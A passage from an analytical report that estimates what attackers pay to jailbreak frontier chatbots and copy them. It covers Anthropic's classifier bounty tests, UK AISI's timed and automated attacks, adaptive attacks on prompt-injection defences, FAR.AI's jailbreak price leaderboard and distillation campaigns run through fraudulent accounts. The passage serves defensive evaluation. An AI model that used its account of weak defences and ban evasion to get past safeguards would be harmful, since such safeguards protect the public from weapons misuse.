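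The cost of recovery also grew faster than model size. Between 150 million and 3 billion parameters, size increased 20-fold and the cost rose about 30- to 80-fold. If that trend continued, recovery would cost very roughly $10,000 to $70,000 for a model a hundred times larger than the largest one tested. This extrapolation is weakly supported because it relies on three model sizes, each trained once. Earlier research on text models also found that the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery did not rise with size. Still, the trend suggests that filtering a very large model might deter attackers with little money, though a company or government could easily pay.

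## Timed red teaming and automated attacks on guarded chatbots

Filtering the pretraining data added at most about $80 to the computing cost of attacking the models tested so far. Published figures for getting past the defences of hosted models, such as classifiers, are much larger, and red teamers often give them in hours of human work.

The best-known figure is Anthropic's 3,000 hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak. It accurately records one test but greatly overstates the time a skilled attacker would need. People later found universal jailbreaks for a similar system in about 27 hours each. The $330 figure for UK AISI's automated attack greatly understates what most attackers would have to pay.

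### Thousands of hours of human attacks

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check users' prompts and the model's answers. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. For the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 actively took part. They had two months to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten.

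None of the 113 submitted reports met that standard. Nine reports answered more than six questions in at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give, and no report answered more than five in similar detail to that model. The result depended partly on which questions Anthropic chose, because they varied widely in difficulty. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question in at least half the detail, but only four answered the hardest.

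The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to deploy. The team also disregarded one report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, because it relied on a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. That was a fair way to judge the classifier, but an attacker can exploit bugs in the surrounding software too.

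In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public for a week and invited people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks fully universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

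The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker might learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

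The universal jailbreak found in the public test is consistent with the result of the first test. If people find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, the rule for failed tries described earlier means that 3,000 hours without a success give 95% confidence only that each one takes at least 1,000 hours on average. One success in 3,700 hours fits that bound. The two tests also used different classifiers and different questions.

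### What a skilled attacker pays

The 3,700 hours are the total for all participants, about 11 per person. They include time spent by beginners, people who gave up and people who tried the same ideas as others. At $50 to $100 an hour, the total would cost $185,000 to $370,000. That is roughly the cost of hiring a similar crowd and paying everyone until one person found a universal jailbreak, whereas a skilled attacker working alone would have to cover only their own time.

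Participants in a later bounty programme found four universal jailbreaks for a rebuilt version of the original system, after a self-reported average of 27 hours each (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). At the same wage, 27 hours cost $1,350 to $2,700, less than a hundredth of the pooled figure.

The 27-hour average is probably too low as a forecast because it covers only people who succeeded. The expected time to achieve a success is the hours per attempt divided by the chance of success. For example, an expert who spends 27 hours on each attempt and succeeds one time in five should expect to spend 135 hours, or $6,750 to $13,500. This is only an illustration, because the actual success rate of skilled attackers is unknown. But the expert would have to fail more than 99% of the time for the expected time to reach the pooled 3,700 hours.

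Prizes are another measure of the price of a jailbreak, because contest sponsors pay only for success. Anthropic offered $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak in the public test, and the maximum rewards in later programmes ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. A criminal sponsor might have to pay more, because many participants would presumably refuse to work for one.

### The successor system

Anthropic has since redesigned the classifiers three times. The latest design in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, Constitutional Classifiers++, screens every conversation using signals from inside the model and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Anthropic says this adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the version it described in 2025. In a month-long trial, the new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

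The table shows what participants in the bounty programmes found. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the chatbot to answer at least six of eight questions in at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

| Version | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Reported time to find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average (universal) |
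| First redesign | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours (universal) |
| Second redesign | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average (high-risk) |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours (high-risk) |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. The new design may well be stronger, but this test was too small to establish it. At the original design's rate of four per 695,000 queries, 198,000 queries would produce an average of 1.1 universal jailbreaks, and none about a third of the time by chance. The same calculation for high-risk jailbreaks gives an average of 3.7, with one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions between programmes, which makes the results harder to compare.

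A bounty programme can also miss what a better-equipped team would find. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the second redesign, using substantial effort and automated tools. The table shows no universal jailbreaks for that version because it covers only the programme.

### Minutes and hours at UK AISI

UK AISI times its own specialists, so its figures do not include failed attempts by a large crowd. In its best-known comparison, from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the time red teamers needed to achieve a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two systems released six months apart. They found and applied an already public attack on the earlier system but had to develop a new one for the later system, which took about 40 times as long.

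The 10 minutes leave out the work of inventing the public attack, while the 7 hours include the work of inventing a new one. If somebody published the new jailbreak and the company did not block it, the next attacker might also need only minutes. The increase still suggests real progress, since the red teamers could no longer rely on a known attack.

Seven hours of work at $50 to $100 an hour costs $350 to $700, but only people with the right experience could do it for that price. The team had been attacking the systems of leading AI companies for two years, and UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours.

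The times also vary widely between companies and subjects. Davies gives these examples:

| What differs | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, on the same model | about 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Company, with recent models | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

A figure for biological weapons on one company's model is therefore a poor guide to another company's model, or even to other subjects on the same model. Model capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness in a public attack competition that UK AISI analysed. UK AISI attributes greater robustness mainly to the effort that companies put into their defences, which many of them concentrate on biological misuse.

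Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric", but it allows comparisons between systems that the same people attacked, and it shows how long a successful attack on each one took. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

### An automated attack for $330

UK AISI's automated attack removes most of the human labour from each use after the first. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues tested it in November 2025 on the classifiers guarding Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, 2026). They scored answers to questions about biological misuse by how many specific technical details each contained. The attack had not trained on these questions, and without it the scores were zero.

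| Target | Queries | Cost | Average score | Best score in 50 tries per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| Anthropic's classifiers, with simple extra prompting | 660,000 | $330 | 68% | 80.4% |
| OpenAI's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The averages exclude queries that returned nothing, and counting those as failures would lower them. The team used different questions for the two companies, so the table does not show whose defence is stronger. UK AISI reports that Anthropic confirmed the attack on its classifiers would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in the company's bounty programme.

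The costs cover only the queries, which were about 0.05 cents each for Anthropic's system and 0.03 cents each for OpenAI's. Three conditions kept the costs this low.

The team had already spent months developing the attack. Reproducing it took a researcher at a leading AI company several weeks, even with UK AISI's help, and the published paper withholds some details.

The accounts' exemption from bans could also matter a great deal, because the attack triggers many flags. Suppose the classifiers flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the company banned each account after 100 flags. The attacker would need 3,300 accounts, which even at $1 each would cost ten times as much as the queries. A company that recognised the pattern across accounts could stop the attack altogether.

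The automated attack only gets past the classifiers. The underlying model is also trained to refuse harmful requests, and the team overcame this training with a jailbreak that a person had found. UK AISI considers such jailbreaks much easier to find than attacks on the classifiers, but the $330 does not include the labour of finding one.

Both companies reproduced the attack before publication and began working on countermeasures. In May 2026, however, researchers at Anthropic reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that their own version of the attack still got past the company's latest classifier on 92–100% of harmful biology requests, depending on the model. They tested single conversations, so the result does not show whether Anthropic would have detected and banned someone running the attack. They also gave no new estimate of its cost.

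### Comparing $330 with 3,700 hours

The pooled labour in Anthropic's public test would cost 560 to 1,120 times as much as the $330. Most of that gap arises because the larger figure includes the time of hundreds of people who failed, while the smaller one leaves out the cost of development.

Including an estimated development cost removes most of the difference. UK AISI says only that the work took months. If it took one person six months, or about 960 hours, the labour would cost $48,000 to $96,000 at the same wage. The pooled figure would then be only about four times as high. A larger team would narrow the gap further, and four people working for six months would spend more hours than all the participants in the public test combined.

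The targets also differed. Participants in the public test attacked the February 2025 classifiers with questions about chemical weapons, while UK AISI attacked the November 2025 classifiers with questions about biology. Standardised tests that estimate the cost of the same attacks on many models avoid some of these problems.

Neither figure is a good estimate of what a real attacker would pay. On the rough assumptions above, a skilled person might have broken the original design for a few thousand dollars, while developing an automated attack from scratch would cost tens of thousands. Each later use would cost a few hundred dollars plus the price of replacement accounts, for as long as the attack kept working.

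### Published defences against adapted attacks

Anthropic described its system to the participants and let them adapt to it, but researchers who propose new defences often test them only on a fixed list of old attacks, or on general attack software that nobody has adjusted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined twelve such defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose and tuned an attack for each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

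One defence, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of a fixed set of prompt injections but 96% of the adapted ones. The adapted attack succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, which tries to detect malicious text, and 76% of the time against MELON, which compares two runs of the model. The success rate against MELON rose to 95% once the attacker knew how it worked.

These results show that the near-zero rates were badly wrong as predictions of what a determined attacker could achieve, but they don't show how much an attack would cost. Nasr and colleagues assumed plentiful computing power and state that they did not aim to measure how hard each defence is to break. In the tests on detectors such as PIGuard, the attack also had access to the detector's confidence, which a commercial service might hide. Two defences could both fail 95% of the time in this kind of test even if one cost a dollar to break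 and the other cost thousands.

People still did better than the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of cases on a selected set of defences and tasks. More than 500 people in an online competition together succeeded in every case. Like the 3,700 hours, this is a combined result for a large group, so we can't infer from it how long one skilled person would need.

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers also did well against prepared attacks, reducing the success rate of 10,000 of them from 86% to 4.4%. Nasr and colleagues' findings suggest that such a figure is of little use for predicting how a defence will do against people who can study it and change their approach. In Anthropic's public test, the first person to get through all eight questions did so on the sixth day.

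### Whether jailbroken answers are worse

The attacker's cost also depends on how much a jailbreak worsens the model's answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, defined this loss as the share of the model's normal accuracy that disappears:

> jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

Checking whether instructions for a weapon are correct is difficult and dangerous, so Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, and then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get the answers. The loss of accuracy varied widely. A jailbreak in which a second model keeps rewriting the request reduced accuracy by up to 92% on school mathematics problems. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced accuracy only slightly, as did fine-tuning. A jailbreak's success rate did not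 predict how much it reduced accuracy, so attackers could not rely on success rate alone to find the jailbreak that gave the best answers.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that two jailbreaks of the kind that had evaded the older classifiers substantially lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions. The model normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with the other. They warned that attackers could probably find methods that lowered the score less.

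Zhu and colleagues, the Anthropic team that had repeated UK AISI's attack, confirmed this in May 2026 by testing 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with harmless science questions. Averaged over all the jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it used as much reasoning as possible, and UK AISI's automated attack reduced its accuracy by only about 2%.

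The table shows what these losses mean for an attacker. The third column gives the factor by which the cost of one correct answer rises, 1 ÷ (1 − tax). The last column compares the attacker's chance of completing a project that needs ten correct answers in a row with that of someone using an unrestricted model, assuming that errors are independent and that the attacker cannot spot them.

| Case | Tax | Cost per correct answer | Relative chance of ten correct answers |
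|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result in 2025 | 92% | 12.5 times | almost zero |
| Haiku 4.5, average jailbreak | 33.1% | 1.5 times | 2% |
| Opus 4.6, average jailbreak | 7.7% | 1.08 times | 45% |
| Opus 4.6, UK AISI's attack | 2% | 1.02 times | 82% |

Even a modest drop in accuracy can therefore matter to a novice who needs many correct steps and cannot check them. Sharma and colleagues argued similarly in 2025 that incomplete answers would make a model far less useful for long scientific processes. An expert who notices mistakes and asks again would lose much less.

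The two studies of the tax seem to disagree about whether it falls as models become more capable. Nikolić and colleagues found that it was about the same for larger and smaller versions of Llama 3.1, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that it fell as models improved. The choice of jailbreaks could explain much of this. Most of those in Zhu and colleagues' 2026 study hide the request in a code, which a more capable model is better at decoding. Some of the highest taxes in Nikolić and colleagues' 2025 study came from jailbreaks that reworded the request, which a more capable model can't necessarily undo. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and counted the best, as a careful attacker would.

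Zhu and colleagues conclude that companies should not rely on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a leading model is safe. The evidence supports this for short questions and the best attacks, although they studied only one company's models and most of their jailbreaks do not get past its current classifiers. The tax could still be large for longer work, since it was higher on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary agent test, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by an average of 40%.

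## Standardised tests that price a jailbreak

Separate red teaming exercises are hard to compare because their attackers, questions and accounting differ. A standardised test runs the same attacks on several models and prices them the same way. In July 2026, FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard put the average price of a universal jailbreak at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the price of one at more than $14,200 for each model.

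The two low prices are reasonable estimates of the running cost for someone who already has FAR.AI's tools. The $14,200 estimate is much less informative, because it applies only to a random search through one set of attacks, and UK AISI's specialists broke pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 within hours.

### Cost per success

The simplest way to price a jailbreak, as described earlier, is to divide the cost per attempt by the attack success rate. This also shows how much more work one defence creates for an attacker than another. In Miah and colleagues' tests, an attacker would need about 6.9 attempts per success against their defence and 3.2 against the best rival, where attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time on average.

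But an average can hide large differences between requests. Suppose half of an attacker's requests succeed 90% of the time and the other half never do. The average rate of 45% implies about 2.2 attempts per success, but the attacker needs only about 1.1 for requests in the first half, and no number of attempts will work for the second. Miah and colleagues' rates are also averages over seven kinds of attack, and a real attacker would pick whichever worked best.

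A success rate measured within a fixed number of tries leaves out even more, because it doesn't show how many tries each success took. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the example of one model that complies on the first attempt and another that complies on the tenth. With a limit of ten tries, both have a success rate of 100%.

Their count of arithmetic operations avoids this problem. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so they can add up the operations used by the target, any model that helps the attacker and the model that judges the answers. They plot the share of requests broken so far against the computation used, and read off how much it takes to reach 50%.

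On the open model Qwen2.5, an attack that optimises its wording mathematically needed 20 trillion operations per request to reach that point on the 0.5-billion-parameter version and 400 trillion on the 7-billion-parameter version, a 20-fold increase. With ready-made templates, the increase was only 2.8-fold, from about 8 trillion to 23 trillion. An attacker with access to both methods would use the templates, so the larger model is less well protected than the 20-fold figure suggests.

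Much of the 20-fold increase also comes from the larger model having 14 times as many parameters, so it takes more computation to run. At about $3.30 per billion billion operations, the rate implied by Maiwald and colleagues' experiments on protein models, 400 trillion operations cost only about a tenth of a cent. Operation counts are useful for comparing attacks, but they don't show whether the cost would deter anyone.

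### How FAR.AI ran its test

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into candidate jailbreaks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500. More than 100 million valid combinations exist, so they tested only a tiny sample.

The requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each. Half asked for specific technical information, and half stated a harmful aim openly. To save money, Timm and colleagues tested the candidates in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

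| Stage | Requests per domain | Share that had to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 8 | 50% |
| Second test | 24 new ones | 50% |
| Full test | all 72 | 75% |

A candidate that passed the full test in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-built candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
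| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates worked, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively. Across the ten pairings of a domain with Grok or Gemini, the two sets' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search therefore seems to be a good way to find where a model is weak, but a poor way to estimate a skilled attacker's costs.

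The published figures allow a rough estimate of what such an attacker would spend. At $58 each, the 63 random jailbreaks for Grok cost about $3,650. The screening stage alone took 40,000 requests (40 for each of 1,000 candidates), so the average request cost at most about 9 cents. Testing one candidate in one domain takes roughly a hundred requests, or about $9. Someone with the expert's experience might need only a few such tests in one of Grok's weak domains. This estimate leaves out the expert's time, which FAR.AI did not price.

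FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates what the $58 bought. It describes an attack that extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested", but the jailbreaks behind the $58 figure needed to work in only one domain. Those from the random search tended to work in just one, and none of them met the standard in biology.

### The cost formula

The $58 is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak can stop at the first, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the expected spending up to that point:

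> expected cost = *c* × *m* × (*N* ÷ *W*) × *r*

- *c* is the average price of a request.
- *m* is the average number of requests spent on each candidate.
- *N* is the number of candidates, and *W* is the number expected to pass every test. *N* ÷ *W* is therefore the average number of candidates the attacker has to try.
- *r* is a correction for near-duplicates.

The attacker's strategy determines *m*. With the screening described earlier, every candidate gets 8 requests, and those that succeed on at least half of them get another 95. If a share *s* of candidates passes the screen, the average is:

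> *m* = 8 + 95*s*

The full set's size, 103 requests, comes from a standard statistical calculation. That is enough to tell a jailbreak that works on 85% of requests from one that works on 75%, with a 20% chance of missing the better one and a 5% chance of accepting the worse one.

Without the screen, *m* is always 103, so the price for Grok 4.5 in chemistry rises from $102 to $719. If the other terms hardly change, the screen's sevenfold saving means about 7% of the candidates passed it. The next table shows the median price across the five domains by screen size.

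| Requests in the screen | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $925 | $3,300 | over $14,200 |
| 1 | $129 | $323 | over $13,900 |
| 3 | $122 | $285 | over $14,000 |
| 8 (FAR.AI's choice) | $164 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| 30 | $323 | $979 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's choice isn't quite the cheapest, because a screen of three requests would save the attacker about a quarter.

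The correction for near-duplicates is harder to justify. Timm and colleagues measure how many techniques each pair of candidates has in common. If all the successful candidates are different, *r* is 1. If ten equally successful candidates all use the same idea, *r* is 10 and the estimated price is ten times as high. But someone drawing candidates at random from this pool would find one of those ten just as quickly if they were all different. The correction makes more sense as a measure of how exposed the model is, because a developer could stop all ten by blocking one idea.

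The two methods rank the models in the same order, as Timm and colleagues point out, but rank domains differently. In FAR.AI's announcement, which uses the simple average, Grok's cheapest domain is cyberattacks, at $24. The formula makes cyberattacks the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke, at $206. This may be because the successful cyber candidates resembled each other or only just passed, either of which raises the price under the formula. A planner deciding which of Grok's domains needs attention first would get opposite answers from the two methods.

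### What "more than $14,200" means

When no candidate works, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite price. Timm and colleagues then set *W* to 3, using the rule for failed tries described earlier. The 3 corresponds to 95% confidence, since ln(0.05) is about −3. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, the rule implies that less than 0.3% of the pool works and that finding a working candidate takes at least 333 tries on average.

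The reasoning depends on random draws from the same pool of techniques. Someone who chooses combinations more skilfully or adds a new technique faces different odds. On Grok, choosing more skilfully among the existing techniques made success 12 times as likely.

The bound applies to the average cost, so an individual attacker could spend less, although Timm and colleagues describe it as what an attacker "will have to spend". If exactly 0.3% of candidates worked, about one attacker in ten would succeed within the first 35 candidates, for roughly $1,500.

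It is also odd that the same $14,200 bound applies to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and to Grok and Gemini in biology, with and without screening. The formula should give different results, because the price of a request varies between models. For example, when Timm and colleagues sent requests with no jailbreak, Anthropic's system blocked all of them before Fable 5 wrote anything, while OpenAI's blocked under 3% of the technical chemistry requests before GPT-5.6 Sol could answer.

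Screening should also lower the bound considerably. If almost no candidate passes the screen, *m* falls from 103 to about 8, which would cut a bound of $14,200 to about $1,100. But the last column of the table above hardly changes, and Timm and colleagues don't explain why. This would make sense if they had counted the cost of the full test for nearly every candidate, at one price for all models.

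For Grok in biology, the bound looks too high even without screening. At no more than 9 cents a request, 103 requests for each of 333 candidates would cost about $3,100, or about $4,700 if all 1,500 candidates count towards the bound. Biology requests would have to cost several times the average to bring the total to $14,200.

The safest reading of "more than $14,200" is therefore that FAR.AI tried 1,500 candidates and none worked. Jailbreaking these models could actually cost much more or much less than that.

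### What the prices leave out

All these prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and collection of techniques. They cover only API charges, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 podcast interview with Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive. Replacement accounts would cost extra, though Gleave considers bans a weak defence because resellers make new accounts cheap. Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks such as UK AISI's and did not check whether the jailbroken answers were correct.

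The automatic grader makes the prices for Grok and Gemini too high. It counted an answer as a success only if the answer complied, addressed the original request and contained enough of the expected harmful detail. Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human judgements of 600 responses and found that it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses.

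The grader's misses matter because a jailbreak needs a score of 75% to pass. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 76%. In biology, where the grader missed 33%, it would score 67% and fail. The misses can't be that even, because some candidates passed in explosives, where the grader missed 27%. Ten expert-built candidates also passed in biology on Grok 4.3, the previous version. Still, the lack of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence than it appears.

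The grader's mistakes are less likely to explain the results for Anthropic and OpenAI. FAR.AI's staff read 200 randomly chosen responses from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks after a second review of the disputed cases.

### Later breaks of the models that held

Skilled testers have broken GPT-5.6, one of the two models that resisted FAR.AI's test, or at least early versions of it. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the model's release, some within hours, according to Penligent, a security company citing OpenAI's documentation. At the $50 to $100 an hour used earlier, a few hours of work would cost a few hundred dollars. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, but UK AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

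In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They give no cost, and the jailbreak may be one that UK AISI found.

Results for the previous model, GPT-5.5, differed in a similar way. According to The Decoder, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak of the model for cyberattack requests in six hours, which would cost $300 to $600 in labour. FAR.AI later tried all 1,500 of its candidates on GPT-5.5 and found nothing. OpenAI had updated the safeguards in between, so the two teams may have tested different defences.

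As an estimate of the least any attacker would pay, $14,200 was too high for the pre-release versions of GPT-5.6, probably by a factor of ten or more. This doesn't disprove FAR.AI's bound, because UK AISI's specialists weren't drawing at random from FAR.AI's pool.

Unsurprisingly, a random search found nothing where specialists succeeded. OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1 to $2 an hour, that would cost $700,000 to $1.4 million. Such a search would presumably find random combinations of public techniques early.

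The evidence against Fable 5 is weaker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe an alleged jailbreak for a narrow range of cyber requests, which led the US government to shut down access to the model days after its launch. A narrow jailbreak would not meet FAR.AI's standard, though it might be enough for a particular attacker. In the podcast interview, Gleave estimates that a determined expert would take weeks to break an Anthropic or OpenAI model. Three weeks of full-time work would cost $6,000 to $12,000. That is close to $14,200, but it is the cost of skilled labour rather than API charges.

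FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as companies released new models, but it does not appear to have published any later prices. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers newer models. In November 2026, it put the chance that a single attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts are independent, one success takes an average of about 18 attempts on Gemini and 71 on GPT. These figures can't be compared with FAR.AI's because they count single successes instead of universal jailbreaks.

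## What real attackers have spent

FAR.AI's prices, like most of the figures so far, come from people who attacked a model to measure it. Incident records, which cover people who attacked for gain, show that recent attempts to copy leading models used hundreds of times as many queries as a well-known $600 imitation from 2023. These attackers also often pay far less per query than the list prices researchers use.

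These records include only attacks that somebody noticed, they rarely give the attacker's budget, and the victim usually decides what to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) points out that Google's reports of this kind are self-assessments in which the company is both victim and hero.

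Real attackers' spending is best documented for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Every query passes through the victim's servers, so the victim can at least count the queries it detects.

### The $600 imitation

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) reported in *Alpaca* that they had spent less than $600 to make a model that behaved much like OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They had OpenAI's model write 52,000 instructions with answers, which cost less than $500, about a cent each. Fine-tuning the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA on them cost less than $100. Five student authors then compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to text-davinci-003's 89.

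The claim covered only single instructions, not long conversations, and the team noted that Alpaca seemed to hallucinate more often than the original. The $600 also left out the researchers' time and what Meta had spent training LLaMA. But many people took this and similar projects as evidence that companies with closed models would soon have no advantage.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that belief by making their own imitations of ChatGPT. They mostly used conversations people had posted online, so their data was free. The copies looked excellent at first, and crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

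But the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse, on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters without expertise missed the errors. Starting from a larger model helped, but adding more imitation data, up to 150 million tokens, hardly did.

Copying a single skill worked much better. A model trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples of one type of factual question quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that type. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a broad copy would need either a stronger starting model or an enormous and more varied dataset, closer in size to pretraining data.

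The $600 figure therefore held up as an upper bound on the cost of imitating a chatbot's style, starting from a free base model, but it was much too low as an estimate of the cost of copying a leading model's general abilities.

### Cheap reasoning models

In early 2025, several teams spent even less than Alpaca had cost to train models that reason step by step. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The fine-tuned model beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, on competition mathematics.

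The training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours, which would cost about $28 at $4 per GPU-hour. That excludes the cost of the open model and the work of choosing the 1,000 questions from a pool of about 59,000.

This is more consistent with the 2023 findings than it may seem, because the skill was fairly narrow and the starting model was much stronger than LLaMA. A thousand examples could not have taught the model much mathematics, so they probably taught it to make better use of what it already knew.

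### Millions of exchanges with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to them using internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. MiniMax, one of the three, redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new model within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing it.

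Anthropic's September report gave much higher counts.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days) | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million (May–July) | Coding, use of software tools, reasoning |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | Coding, use of software tools |
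| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May–July) | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million (17 days) | Reasoning, cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days) | Coding, conversations |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, roughly 12 times the February total. Some of the increase could come from better detection. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that Alibaba's operators had collected 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The two periods overlap, so the Alibaba counts can't be added together. If the June count was complete, Alibaba must have averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day for the following eight weeks. That is possible, since Anthropic measured a peak of nearly 3 million a day, but the June count may also have missed many exchanges.

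The counts could also overstate the amount of training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and engineering, and some accounts in its pool carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Google and OpenAI reported similar activity in February. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. In a memo to Congress, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Just Security reported that OpenAI also told Congress that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had gone through other companies' services to hide their origin.

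### What the campaigns cost

None of these companies has published what the attackers paid, so any price depends on a guess about the length of an exchange:

> cost = exchanges × tokens per exchange × price per token

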